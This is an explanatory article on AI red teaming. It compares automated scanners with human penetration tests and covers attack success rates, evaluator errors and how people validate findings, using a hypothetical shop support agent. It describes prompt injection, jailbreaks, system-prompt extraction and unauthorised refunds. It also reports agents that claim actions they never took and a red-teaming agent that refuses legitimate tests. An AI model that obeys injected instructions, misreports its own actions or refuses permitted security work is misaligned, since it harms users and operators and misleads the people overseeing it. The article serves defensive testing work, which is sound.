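# Human-validated security testing and automated scanning as evidence about AI systems

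## What do a scan and a human test of an AI system each produce?

Security testing of an AI system, also called red teaming, means attacking the system on purpose to find out how it fails. The systems here are large language models and the products that companies build on them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often using an adversary's methods.

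A scanner is software that sends a set of attacks to a system and scores the responses automatically. A human tester explores the system for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. If the testers work against an agreed target within a time limit and report what they exploited, the exercise is called a penetration test, a term from ordinary computer security. Some rules ask for only one of scanning and penetration testing, but many teams use both automated and human methods. Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that this volume made fully manual testing impractical.

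A scan produces a percentage, while a human test produces a few written findings, each describing a reported security failure and the evidence for it. Converting either result into the other is hard, and attempts to do so cause much of the confusion about AI test reports.

### Models, applications and agents

What counts as a failure depends on what the testers attack. The simplest target is a model by itself, which takes in text and returns text, so any harm starts with the text of its reply. Its typical security failure is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for a crime.

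An application is a model with other software around it. The developer adds standing instructions (the system prompt), and often filters and a store of documents for the model to draw on. These additions can give an attacker something to steal. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an application that should only summarise a company's database might reveal the rows themselves to a stranger.

An agent also takes actions. Its software prompts the model, carries out the action that the model selects, puts the result into the next prompt and repeats. An agent fails when it takes an action it shouldn't, such as issuing a refund that nobody authorised. A common cause is prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It is possible because models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker may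 type the text into the chat or leave it in a web page or document that the system will read later. When the text is in a page or document, the victim is often the system's own user.

An agent can answer politely while a tool call sends private data to an outsider, and testers who read only the replies can miss this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such an agent passes a test for harmful text but fails a test for harmful action.

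The same model can be used in very different products, so a good test result for the model does not show that the product a customer buys is safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that one model could run both a writing assistant and a tool that summarises patient records, though the second carries more risk. A product can also have flaws unrelated to its model. Their team broke into a video-processing product through an outdated component, a conventional flaw that a test of the model alone would not have found.

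### Why the same test can come out differently

Most ordinary software gives the same output for the same input. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how this randomness affects refusals. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds. A second model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got replies with different labels.

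Even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part, 5% to 12% of requests changed label across the five runs. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judging model.

In Larsen's data, at least 72% of requests got the same label all 20 times, so SC Media, a security trade outlet, overstates the problem when it claims that random outputs make it impossible to develop reproducible exploits by standard methods. Larsen used small models and plain requests without any jailbreak technique, so the exact figures may not transfer to a large commercial system. But they suggest that testers should treat a failure as happening at some rate, and run an attack several times before writing that it works or doesn't.

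If a tester reads a database that should be closed to her, the attack clearly succeeded. Success is harder to judge when an attack produces text that may be harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a team may find a prompt that elicits a bad response and still not know how often it will work or why it worked. Whether the response is harmful can also be subjective, and settling it takes a detailed written policy. In Larsen's results, 89% of the 112 requests that touched on copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Copyright is also the category where reasonable people would disagree about whether the reply does any harm.

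Finally, the system changes after the test. The provider may retrain the model, edit the system prompt, swap a safety filter or route requests to a different model, all under the same product name. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked nine providers in *Silent Updates* and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents.

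Updates don't reliably make systems safer, either. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that the test's evaluator judges successful. The rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared how often an older and a newer model from each of nine product families broke rules when acting as agents in 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the nine changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT's rose by 14.9 percentage points.

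An update is easy to confuse with chance, though. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function on two consecutive days. The first version passed every test, and the second failed a security test. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, but random variation between replies could produce the same result, and two runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

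### One support agent, tested twice

Suppose an online shop has a customer-support agent that can read account records, send email and issue refunds. It must not show one customer another customer's records or pay a refund without authorisation. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes similar risks among its 46 attack scenarios, which are built around ten open-source agent applications. Its shop scenarios include an agent that emails customer data to an attacker and one that pays an unauthorised refund.

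The shop starts with a scan. An engineer connects a scanner to the agent's chat window, chooses the attack categories and runs it overnight. She might use PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, which supplies sets of prompts, converters that rewrite them, automated attack strategies and scorers. Her scan tries 100 different attacks ten times each, to allow for chance. The scanner records the attack, the agent's response and a score for each attempt. The evaluator that assigns the score can be a text-matching rule, a language model or a person. By morning, 60 of the 1,000 attempts have been scored as successes, an attack success rate (ASR) of 6%.

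This is useful because she can run the same scan after the next model update and compare the results. But the 6% depends on this set of attacks as much as on the agent. If half of the 100 attacks never work and she deletes them, the attack success rate (ASR) doubles to 12%, even though the agent is no less secure than before.

She also doesn't yet know what happened in those 60 attempts. In some, the agent may have said it had emailed the account details when it had sent nothing. Zhou and colleagues look for evidence that protected information reached someone who should not have it, rather than accepting the agent's claim as proof of a leak. In their shop scenario, this means checking the outgoing email for real customer data.

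Next the shop hires two testers for a week and gives them ordinary customer accounts. They spend the first day asking harmless questions to learn which tools the agent has and when it checks a customer's identity. On the third day one of them notices that the agent relies too heavily on a field that customers can edit. By the fourth day they can get it to reveal the address on a second test account, which works in seven of ten attempts.

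Human testers alternate between attacking and judging, and each odd reply changes what they try next. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found this pattern across earlier exercises, while automated pipelines mostly gave attacking and judging to separate components. Automation can also adapt, since many pipelines feed the evaluator's score back into the next attack. But somebody has to define that score beforehand, and a person can notice a problem that no score covers.

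The testers' product is a written finding. Microsoft's red team breaks its findings into standard parts, and the shop's would look roughly like this:

| Part of the finding | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| System | The live support agent, with its tools and the date of the test |
| Actor | Any customer with an ordinary account |
| Procedure | The steps to reproduce the failure, with logs of all ten attempts |
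| Weakness | The agent trusts text that customers can edit |
| Impact | One customer can read another customer's address |

A developer can act on this finding the same afternoon. However, the testers did not count the dozens of ideas they dropped as unpromising, so nobody can work out a success rate for the week. The figure of seven out of ten applies to one attack after they had refined it. The agent may also have other weaknesses, since two other testers might have found something else.

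### What "human-validated" can mean

If the shop now tells its customers that its security results are "human-validated", it could mean any of three things.

"Human-validated" could mean that a person found the failure, as the two testers did. That is good evidence of the address leak, but it doesn't show whether the scanner's 60 reported successes are real.

"Human-validated" could mean that a person confirmed what a machine had found. The engineer opens the log for each of the 60 attempts the scanner scored as successes, checks whether data or money actually moved, and reruns the attack. This comes closest to human validation in the strict sense, where a person checks that a finding is real, repeatable and harmful in the system where it turned up. If she throws out 20 of the findings, the shop can trust the remaining 40. But nobody has looked at the 940 attempts the scanner scored as failures.

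"Human-validated" can also mean that a person checked a sample of the scanner's verdicts. The engineer draws 100 of the 1,000 rows at random, labels them without seeing the verdicts, and then compares. This gives her a rough estimate of how often the scanner wrongly reports a success and how often it misses one. But the sample will contain only about six of the 60 reported successes, so most of the individual findings remain unconfirmed.

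People also do different jobs in red-teaming research. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that people in red-teaming studies most often write the attacks, and that some instructions also have them review the outputs for violations. To interpret "human-validated", a reader needs to know which job the humans did and on how many of the results.

### Real failures and reported failures

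Suppose the engineer checks all 1,000 attempts instead of a sample. She can then sort them by what the scanner reported and what actually happened.

| | Attack really succeeded | Attack really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scored as a success** | 40 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| **Scored as a failure** | 10 (evaluator misses) | 930 (true negatives) | 940 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

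A false positive is an attempt that the evaluator scored as a successful attack when it was not one. An evaluator miss is an attack that succeeded and that the evaluator scored as failed. Three rates follow from the table:

- **Precision** is the share of reported successes that are real: 40 / 60, or 67%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of failed attacks that the evaluator scored as successes: 20 / 950, or 2.1%.
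- The **false-negative rate** is the share of successful attacks that the evaluator scored as failures: 10 / 50, or 20%.

The true attack success rate (ASR) is 5%, close to the 6% that the scanner reported. This is partly luck, because false positives raise the reported rate and misses lower it. The total can therefore be believable even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

The first two rates are easy to confuse. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of about 2% for this scanner even though one in three of the failures it reports is false. The gap widens as the system gets safer. If the shop repairs most of the weaknesses, so that only five of the next 1,000 attempts actually succeed, and the evaluator's error rates stay the same, it will catch four of the five and raise about 21 false alarms. Precision drops from 67% to 16%, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

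Some attempts fit none of the four cells. If the connection times out before the attack reaches the agent, the agent has not resisted the attack. Zhou and colleagues record such runs separately.

Search misses are more important than evaluator misses. A search miss is a failure that exists in the system but that no attempted attack triggered. The address leak is one, because the scanner attacked only through the chat window and never touched the field that the testers exploited. The false-negative rate of 20% excludes search misses because it covers only attempted attacks. A better evaluator would catch the ten evaluator misses, even from the old logs. Finding a search miss takes different attacks, more attempts or another tester, because the logs contain nothing to re-score.

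Sometimes a slightly longer search finds a weakness that a shorter one would miss. In one of Zhou and colleagues' case studies, the red-teaming tool Promptfoo had five messages to extract a confidential memo from an office assistant. The assistant refused at first, but disclosed all three protected values in reply to the fifth message. With a budget of four messages, the run would have ended without a leak and the weakness would have gone unreported.

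### Measuring agreement between raters

The table is accurate only if the engineer's labels are correct. She can check a refund against the payment records, but she has to use judgement to decide whether a reply is a bit too helpful, and a colleague might judge differently. A common precaution is to have two raters label the same responses independently and measure how far they agree.

Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

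kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often two raters would be expected to agree if both guessed but kept their own totals of yes and no. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes how to calculate it by multiplying the two raters' shares of yes, multiplying their shares of no, and adding the results.

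Suppose two raters label 100 responses for whether the attack succeeded. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 50. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater saying yes to five. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater says yes 45 times and no 55 times, so chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.80.

Larsen's study shows why correcting for chance agreement matters. His two judging models agreed on 89.1% of labels, almost the same rate as the raters above, but their kappa was only 0.62, which implies chance agreement of about 71%. Most of the replies were refusals, and two judges that label most replies "refusal" will often agree even if neither has any skill.

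Kappa can be hard to interpret in security tests because real successes are often rare. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a paper on tumour cells, reports that researchers generally regard a kappa of 0.6 or more as substantial agreement, but that its meaning depends on how common positive ratings are. Suppose the two raters both say yes to only 2 responses, both say no to 90 and split the other 8 evenly. Their agreement rises to 92%, but kappa falls to 0.29. A report that quotes a kappa should therefore include the counts behind it.

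Even a kappa of 1 would only show that the raters agree. If both believe the agent whenever it claims to have sent an email, they will agree but both be wrong whenever that claim is false.

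## How does a scanner decide that an attack succeeded?

To calculate an attack success rate, a scanner assembles a set of attacks, sends them to the target, records the responses, labels each response a success or a failure, and averages the labels. Labelling causes most of the problems, but the other four steps also affect the result.

These steps are easiest to follow in garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, because each step has its own component. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare the scanner to Nmap, which finds the machines on a network by sending them packets and analysing the replies. Similarly, garak sends prompts to a model and analyses its responses.

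### From attack set to percentage

garak stores its attacks in probes, and each probe targets one kind of weakness. One tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, for example, and another tests whether it will go along with a false claim. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories of probe, most with between one and five probes. A single probe can send thousands of prompts.

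Many probes send every target the same fixed list of prompts. This makes results easy to compare, but Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed plan is brittle and covers only a small part of what a user could type. Promptfoo, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI according to its project page, generates its attacks instead. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes plugins that write the inputs for each type of vulnerability and strategies that determine how to deliver them. Two companies that scan with Promptfoo may therefore face quite different attacks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

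The target can be anything that takes an input and returns text, such as a model, a finished product or a few lines of Python. So the shop's engineer has to check that she has connected garak to the support agent, not the model underneath it.

garak logs every prompt and response, and writes the attacks scored as successes to a separate "hit log". The hit log is the natural place for a busy reviewer to start, but it can only reveal false positives. The evaluator misses are all in the full log, among the attempts that look harmless.

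An evaluator then judges whether the attack succeeded. garak calls it a detector, PyRIT a scorer and Promptfoo a grader. garak attaches detectors to each probe, so choosing an attack also selects a definition of success. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found the same pairing of attacker and evaluator in all four scanners they examined in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. A garak detector gives each response a score between 0 and 1. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit by default.

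The last step is to average the labels. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the attack success rate (ASR) as:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is one of N attacks, M(xᵢ) is the model's response to it, and E is the evaluator, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The ASR is the mean of these values, so it measures how often E labels an attack a success, not how often attacks really work. It therefore depends on the evaluator and the set of attacks as well as the model. A company can lower its ASR without changing the model by switching to an evaluator that is stricter about what counts as a success.

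### Choices in the arithmetic

Even after every attack has been labelled, the success rate can depend on which attacks are counted. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, the documentation for another testing tool, gives an example with six attacks, of which three succeeded, two failed and one crashed. The tool leaves out the crash and reports a success rate of 60%. Counting the crash as a failed attack would give 50%.

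A bigger choice is whether to count replies or prompts. Suppose garak sends five prompts five times each, and each prompt works once. Five of the 25 replies are successes, so the pooled ASR is 20%. But an attacker who can try each prompt five times would succeed with every one. garak's *Reporting* describes a second measure, hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds, averaged over the prompts. In this example, hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%. hit@5 is closer to the real risk for a chatbot that anyone can message repeatedly.

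garak also prints a confidence interval around the ASR when it has at least 30 results. This covers the luck of the draw in sampling. It covers the detector's mistakes only if somebody has measured that detector's error rates, and otherwise garak calculates the interval as if the detector were perfect. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that some detectors have no such measurements. A narrow interval can therefore surround a badly wrong number.

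Finally, garak converts results into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One of the grades compares the target's pass rate with those of a reference set of recent models, so a model's grade can drop because other models improved.

### Text rules and language-model judges

Evaluators come in two main types. A text rule checks the response for particular words or patterns. A language-model judge reads the response, usually along with the attack and some instructions, and returns a verdict.

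The text rule takes almost no compute, even on a million responses, and always gives the same text the same label. A judge needs a model call for every response, and it may label the same response differently on a second run, as Larsen's judging model sometimes did. The judge's provider may also update it between scans. A team that wants to follow its ASR over time needs to record which version of the judge it used and rescore some old responses whenever that version changes.

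Text rules can fail because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. One of garak's detectors has a list of phrases from ChatGPT's refusals and counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of them. A refusal worded differently therefore produces a false positive. F5, a security vendor, gives the example of a specialised model that refuses by replying only "[no]". The built-in phrases in F5's scanner don't include that reply, so the scanner can flag it as a possible vulnerability until the user adds it.

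The rule can also miss a successful attack. Suppose the shop's agent replies, "I'm sorry, I can't share account details, but the parcel is going to 12 Mill Lane." The rule finds the apology and scores the attack as failed, even though the agent leaked the address.

A judge can handle both of those replies if it is told what the system is for. In one of Promptfoo's sample grading instructions, "I've booked your flight" is a failure because nobody authorised the booking. The same reply would be acceptable from a travel agent with permission to book, but a judge without that information could easily report a false positive. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* names a poorly specified purpose as the main cause of false positives.

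Judges also miss successful attacks. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, describes a Promptfoo test of an application's access controls. The tool reported that 93.33% of the cases had passed. When the testers read the responses, they found one successful attack the judge had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. Those percentages imply only 15 test cases, so the judge had missed one of two failures.

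Many tools mix the two types. F5's scanner tries the text rule first and calls a judge only if no refusal phrase matches. garak now also offers a small classifier, trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples to recognise refusals however the model words them. This solves problems like the "[no]" one more generally, but the classifier still detects only refusals, so an off-topic reply that neither refuses nor helps would count as a successful attack.

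PyRIT has yes/no scorers for whether the attacker achieved the objective and graded scorers for how harmful a response is, often on a scale of 1 to 5. To include a graded score in an attack success rate (ASR), somebody must pick a cut-off that turns it into a yes or a no. If one team counts scores of 3 and above as successes and another counts only 4 and above, they can report different rates from identical scores.

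### Changing only the evaluator

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by keeping everything else fixed. They ran garak 0.13.2 on three models: Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used 25 of garak's attack categories, with up to 100 prompts in each, and ran every scan three times at temperature zero. This produced about 23,000 responses.

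They then labelled each response twice. One label came from garak's default evaluator for that attack. Of garak's built-in evaluators, 82% are text rules and other simple heuristics, and the rest are models. The other label came from Grok-4.1, which they instructed to judge whether the attack had succeeded. For each category they calculated a disagreement rate:

D = (number of responses with different labels) / (number of responses)

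The researchers treated a category as unreliable if the evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of its responses. Of the 25 categories, 22 exceeded that threshold, and in six of them the evaluators disagreed on more than half of the responses. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading, which tests whether a model accepts false claims.

A high D shows that the individual labels are unreliable, but the two evaluators' ASRs may differ by less than D. If one evaluator marks 30 of 100 responses as successes and the other marks a different 30 with no overlap, D is 60% while both report an ASR of 30%. The ASRs can differ by at most D, and they differ by that much only when the same evaluator marks the success in every disagreement.

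Disagreement also doesn't show which evaluator is right. For this, Erez and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 unreliable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. They took its labels as the reference. On average, garak's default evaluators matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time. The averages hide big differences between categories:

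| Attack category | Default evaluator matched the reference | Grok-4.1 matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (accepting false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen (writing malicious code) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic (engaging with controversial topics) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| ANSI Escape (printing terminal control codes) | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning (repeating known test signatures) | 100.0% | 97.8% |
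| Leak Replay (reproducing training text) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP (an automated jailbreak method) | 82.1% | 74.6% |

The default evaluators did better only in the categories in the last four rows, and the difference in ANSI Escape is negligible. In three of the four, success means that a particular string appears in the output, which a text rule can check. A judge can more easily err there because it may count a near match as a success.

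Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the default evaluator's 2% for Misleading probably means it was applying a different definition of success. garak's detector for misleading claims counts a hit whenever the response fails to contradict the claim. A reply that avoids the question would therefore be a hit, but a judge looking for agreement with the claim could score it as a failed attack. Topic may have a similar problem. Neither evaluator matched the reference much more than half the time, and Erez and colleagues suggest that low scores from both may mean the attack's success criterion is ambiguous.

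Better labels were fairly cheap. Using Grok-4.1 as the judge for every unreliable category added $5.25 to a scan that cost between $14 and $15, and nearly half of the judge's input came from one category with very long prompts. Replacing only the few worst default evaluators added 15 cents and raised the average match from 72% to 81.9%. Replacing 17 of the 22 gave the best result, 89.9%. The team used the same responses to choose which evaluators to replace and to measure the improvement, so other users should expect a slightly smaller gain.

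The study's main weakness is that it measures accuracy as agreement with GPT-5.2, and two language models may judge success by similar criteria that a text rule doesn't use. To check GPT-5.2's labels, the paper's first author labelled 200 responses himself. His labels matched GPT-5.2's on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled the attack successful and he did not.

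If GPT-5.2 is wrong on 7% of responses, correcting its errors could change each evaluator's accuracy by at most seven points. Grok-4.1 leads the default evaluators by 17 points, so it would still be slightly ahead in the worst case. The results for single categories are much less reliable, because 200 responses across 25 categories is only about eight per category, and three of GPT-5.2's errors were in ANSI Escape. The human labels also came from one person, who applied the same success criteria as the model judge. His labels can therefore be evidence that GPT-5.2 applied those criteria well, but not that the criteria were better than garak's.

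The finding that labels change when the evaluator changes doesn't depend on GPT-5.2. It means that an attack success rate is hard to interpret if the scan results don't name the evaluator.

### When the evaluator also steers the attack

Erez and colleagues could rescore old responses because the target's replies didn't depend on the evaluator. In many newer scans, the replies do depend on it. PyRIT, for example, can hold a conversation in which an attacker model writes each message after reading the target's last reply. In these multi-turn attacks, a verdict of "True" from the scorer ends the attack immediately (Microsoft, 2026). The evaluator therefore affects which messages the scanner sends as well as how the replies are scored. If the engineer switches evaluators, she has to run the whole scan again, because some conversations that the old evaluator ended would have continued under the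 new one.

Repeated scoring also increases false positives. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and the target resists every attack. If the judge scores each turn of a ten-turn conversation and its errors are independent, it will wrongly report a success in about 18% of conversations (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Missed successes matter less, because the attack continues and may succeed again on a later turn.

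An attacker model can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes if it is trained on the judge's verdicts. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write attacks, rewarding it whenever a language-model judge scored an attack as successful. They then tested it on goals absent from its training and scored those attacks with garak's detectors instead of the judge. The trained model still wrote more successful attacks than the original one. Since the evaluator was different, the improvement can't come only from exploiting the judge's mistakes, although garak's detectors also make errors.

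### Agents that run the whole scan

The next step in automation is to let an agent choose the attacks as well. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe one from their security company, Dreadnode. An operator types a goal in plain English. The agent then selects attack methods from a catalogue of more than 45, ways to reword the prompts, and scorers to judge the responses. It writes a script that combines them, runs it, and records the results as findings, each with a severity rating and tags for common security standards.

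In their case study, the agent tested Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, against 68 harmful goals. It used three attack methods and five ways of presenting the prompts, one of which left them unchanged. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. Each attack was a series of attempts, with an average of about 11.5 per attack and 7,727 in all. A success rate per attack is therefore not comparable with the shop's 6%, which counts single attempts.

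Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, but their counts also support a lower figure. The judge classed 401 of the 674 attacks as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. Jailbreaks and partial successes together make up 62% of the attacks. The 85% matches the share of attacks that produced a finding of any severity, 573 out of 674. That is 152 more attacks than the jailbreaks and partial successes combined, which equals the number of low-severity findings, so the 85% apparently includes 152 responses that the judge classed as refusals.

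The same language model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the results, so the two jobs may share a blind spot. The paper gives no error rate for the judge, but Dheekonda and colleagues warn that such judges can hallucinate or overstate severity, for instance by scoring a partly compliant answer with safety disclaimers as a full jailbreak. Their platform lets a person reclassify any finding and then recalculates the totals, which they say reduces the problem without removing it.

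They also say that the agent may misunderstand the operator's goal or choose a poor strategy, and that they have not compared its choices with those of expert testers. They add that no catalogue of attacks can be complete, and that the three hours covered only a small part of theirs. They expect a full assessment to take days, an estimate based on their own internal work rather than a controlled comparison with manual testing.

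Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Dheekonda also told the outlet that the agent sometimes refuses to run a test because its underlying model mistakes a legitimate test for a harmful request. Models with stricter safeguards decline to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, so the team used Kimi. Such refusals can leave untested the subjects where a failure would be most serious, and a reader who sees only the ASR would not notice the gap.

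Running hundreds of attacks in an afternoon also shifts work to the people who review the results. The case study produced 232 findings rated critical, and Help Net Security notes that a team must still separate the real risks from the scorer's mistakes. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person almost 39 hours, about 13 times as long as the scan.

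## What does a person do to validate a finding?

The scan of the shop's support agent ended with 60 attempts scored as successes. To validate one of them, the engineer has to establish that it is real, repeatable and harmful in this shop. She works through seven questions, and an alert that fails an early one needs no further work:

1. Does the attack work again in a fresh session, and how often?
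2. Is the output what it appears to be?
3. Did the behaviour break a rule?
4. What harm could it do in this deployment?
5. Which other alerts have the same cause?
6. How severe is it?
7. Does the attack still work after the repair?

In one of the 60 alerts, the scanner's language-model judge decided that the agent had revealed its system prompt. In another, it decided that the agent had paid a $60 refund without authorisation.

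### Two alerts from the support agent

The engineer repeats each attack 20 times from a test account. She opens a new session each time, because earlier messages can change how the agent responds. The first attack produces something that looks like a system prompt in 18 of the 20 runs. The agent announces a refund in 8 of the 20 runs of the second attack.

Organisers of the second Generative Red Team event, a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, also wanted to know how often attacks worked. Participants attacked one open language model, OLMo, and reported the flaws they found. According to CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, so a single bad output was not enough.

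An attack that fails every rerun may still have worked the first time. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has about a 12% chance of failing 20 reruns in a row. If payment records show that the original attempt moved money, the engineer should report a rare success instead of deleting the alert.

Next she checks whether the output is real. A language model can write a convincing system prompt that has nothing to do with its own. The shop wrote the real one, so she compares it with the 18 texts. Their rules differ, and none of the texts matches the original. The agent made them up, so she rejects the first alert as a false positive. This is harder for an outside tester who can't see the real prompt, because large differences between the 18 texts would suggest invention, but 18 identical texts could be invented too. Other outputs need their own checks. For example, a reviewer has to run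 supposedly working malicious code on an isolated machine and look up a "leaked" account number in the customer database.

For the refund, she opens the payment records. Money moved in three of the eight runs. In the other five, the agent announced a refund but never called the payment tool, so a judge that read only the chat could have counted all eight. Three successes in 20 runs is a rate of 15%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

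She then needs a written rule to compare the behaviour with. The shop lets the agent refund up to $20 by itself and requires staff approval for anything larger, so the $60 refunds broke the rule, but a $15 refund would not have. The DEF CON organisers had no standard definition of a flaw, so they used the model card, a document that describes how the model and its guardrails are supposed to behave. CSET reports that behaviour had to violate the model card significantly to count as a flaw.

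Human review can eliminate most of a scan's findings, as an example from ordinary software shows. curl is an open-source tool for transferring data, included in billions of devices. In May 2026 its maintainers received a scan of its code by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had at first restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that after several hours' work the curl team had cut the list to one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

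According to the scan's own notes, the model had rechecked every candidate against the source code. Its errors were mainly about what counts as a vulnerability, which rereading the code does not settle. Five findings are too few to give a general error rate, but many other reports to curl have also described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Of the first 477 reports to its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws, 73 were vulnerabilities and 92 were bugs with no security impact, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts.

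The harm from the refund depends on how the shop works. Refunds go back to the original payment card, so an attacker has to buy something first and can recover no more than the price. But any customer can try, each try takes only a few messages, and 15% of tries succeed.

When the possible harm comes from text, the reviewer has to judge the conversation, because there is no record, such as a payment, to look up. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the two scores that Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, gives each conversation. One rates how harmful the request was. The other rates how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation of an attack does, because the user only has to find a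 target and doesn't have to write the code.

The two scores together set the severity. When a model gives the user a working tool for finding weaknesses, Scale AI rates the failure as medium if the request was about the user's own code, but as critical if it named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation, because attackers can split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Graders also ignore cover stories, so claiming to be a penetration tester doesn't change the score.

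The engineer now looks for other alerts with the same cause. Eleven more of the scan's real successes were refunds, obtained with four different attacks. In all twelve cases, the refund software did not check the agent's claim that a supervisor had approved the payment. These count as one finding because one repair fixes them all, and reporting twelve would exaggerate how many weaknesses the agent has. Grouping is less certain when the fault is in the model, because nobody can identify the line of code that caused it.

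She rates the finding as medium, because the attacker's gain is capped and no customer data leaks. People who find a flaw tend to rate it higher than those who have to fix it. Stenberg says it is normal for a researcher to consider a problem several degrees worse than the curl team does. The bounty gave researchers a reason to rate flaws higher, since it paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one.

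Finally, a developer changes the refund software so that it looks for the approval in the staff system. The engineer repeats the attack 40 times to see whether the repair worked. Ten attempts would be too few, because an attack with an unchanged 15% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 20% of the time. The chance of 40 failures in a row is below 0.2%. She also reruns the other refund attacks, tries new wordings and requests some legitimate refunds, since a repair that blocked every refund would pass the security retest. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks. Microsoft ran several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models.

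### Who can do which step?

"A person checked it" can refer to people with very different skills. Four kinds of reviewer are common:

| Reviewer | Can usually decide | Usually needs help with |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained labeller**, who applies written scoring rules to many responses | Whether a reply meets a clear definition of failure | Whether technical content is correct, and whether an action really happened |
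| **Domain expert**, such as a doctor or a malware analyst | Whether the content would work and how dangerous it is | Repeating the attack, and tracing its cause in the software |
| **Penetration tester** | Whether the attack repeats, what it changed, what caused it and whether the repair holds | Harms outside computer security |
| **Bounty triager**, who sorts reports from outsiders hoping for a reward | Whether the report is in scope, repeatable and new, with a first severity rating | Specialist harms and the final severity |

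A labeller could have rejected the first alert if the shop had given her the real system prompt, but she could not have confirmed the refund from the chat alone.

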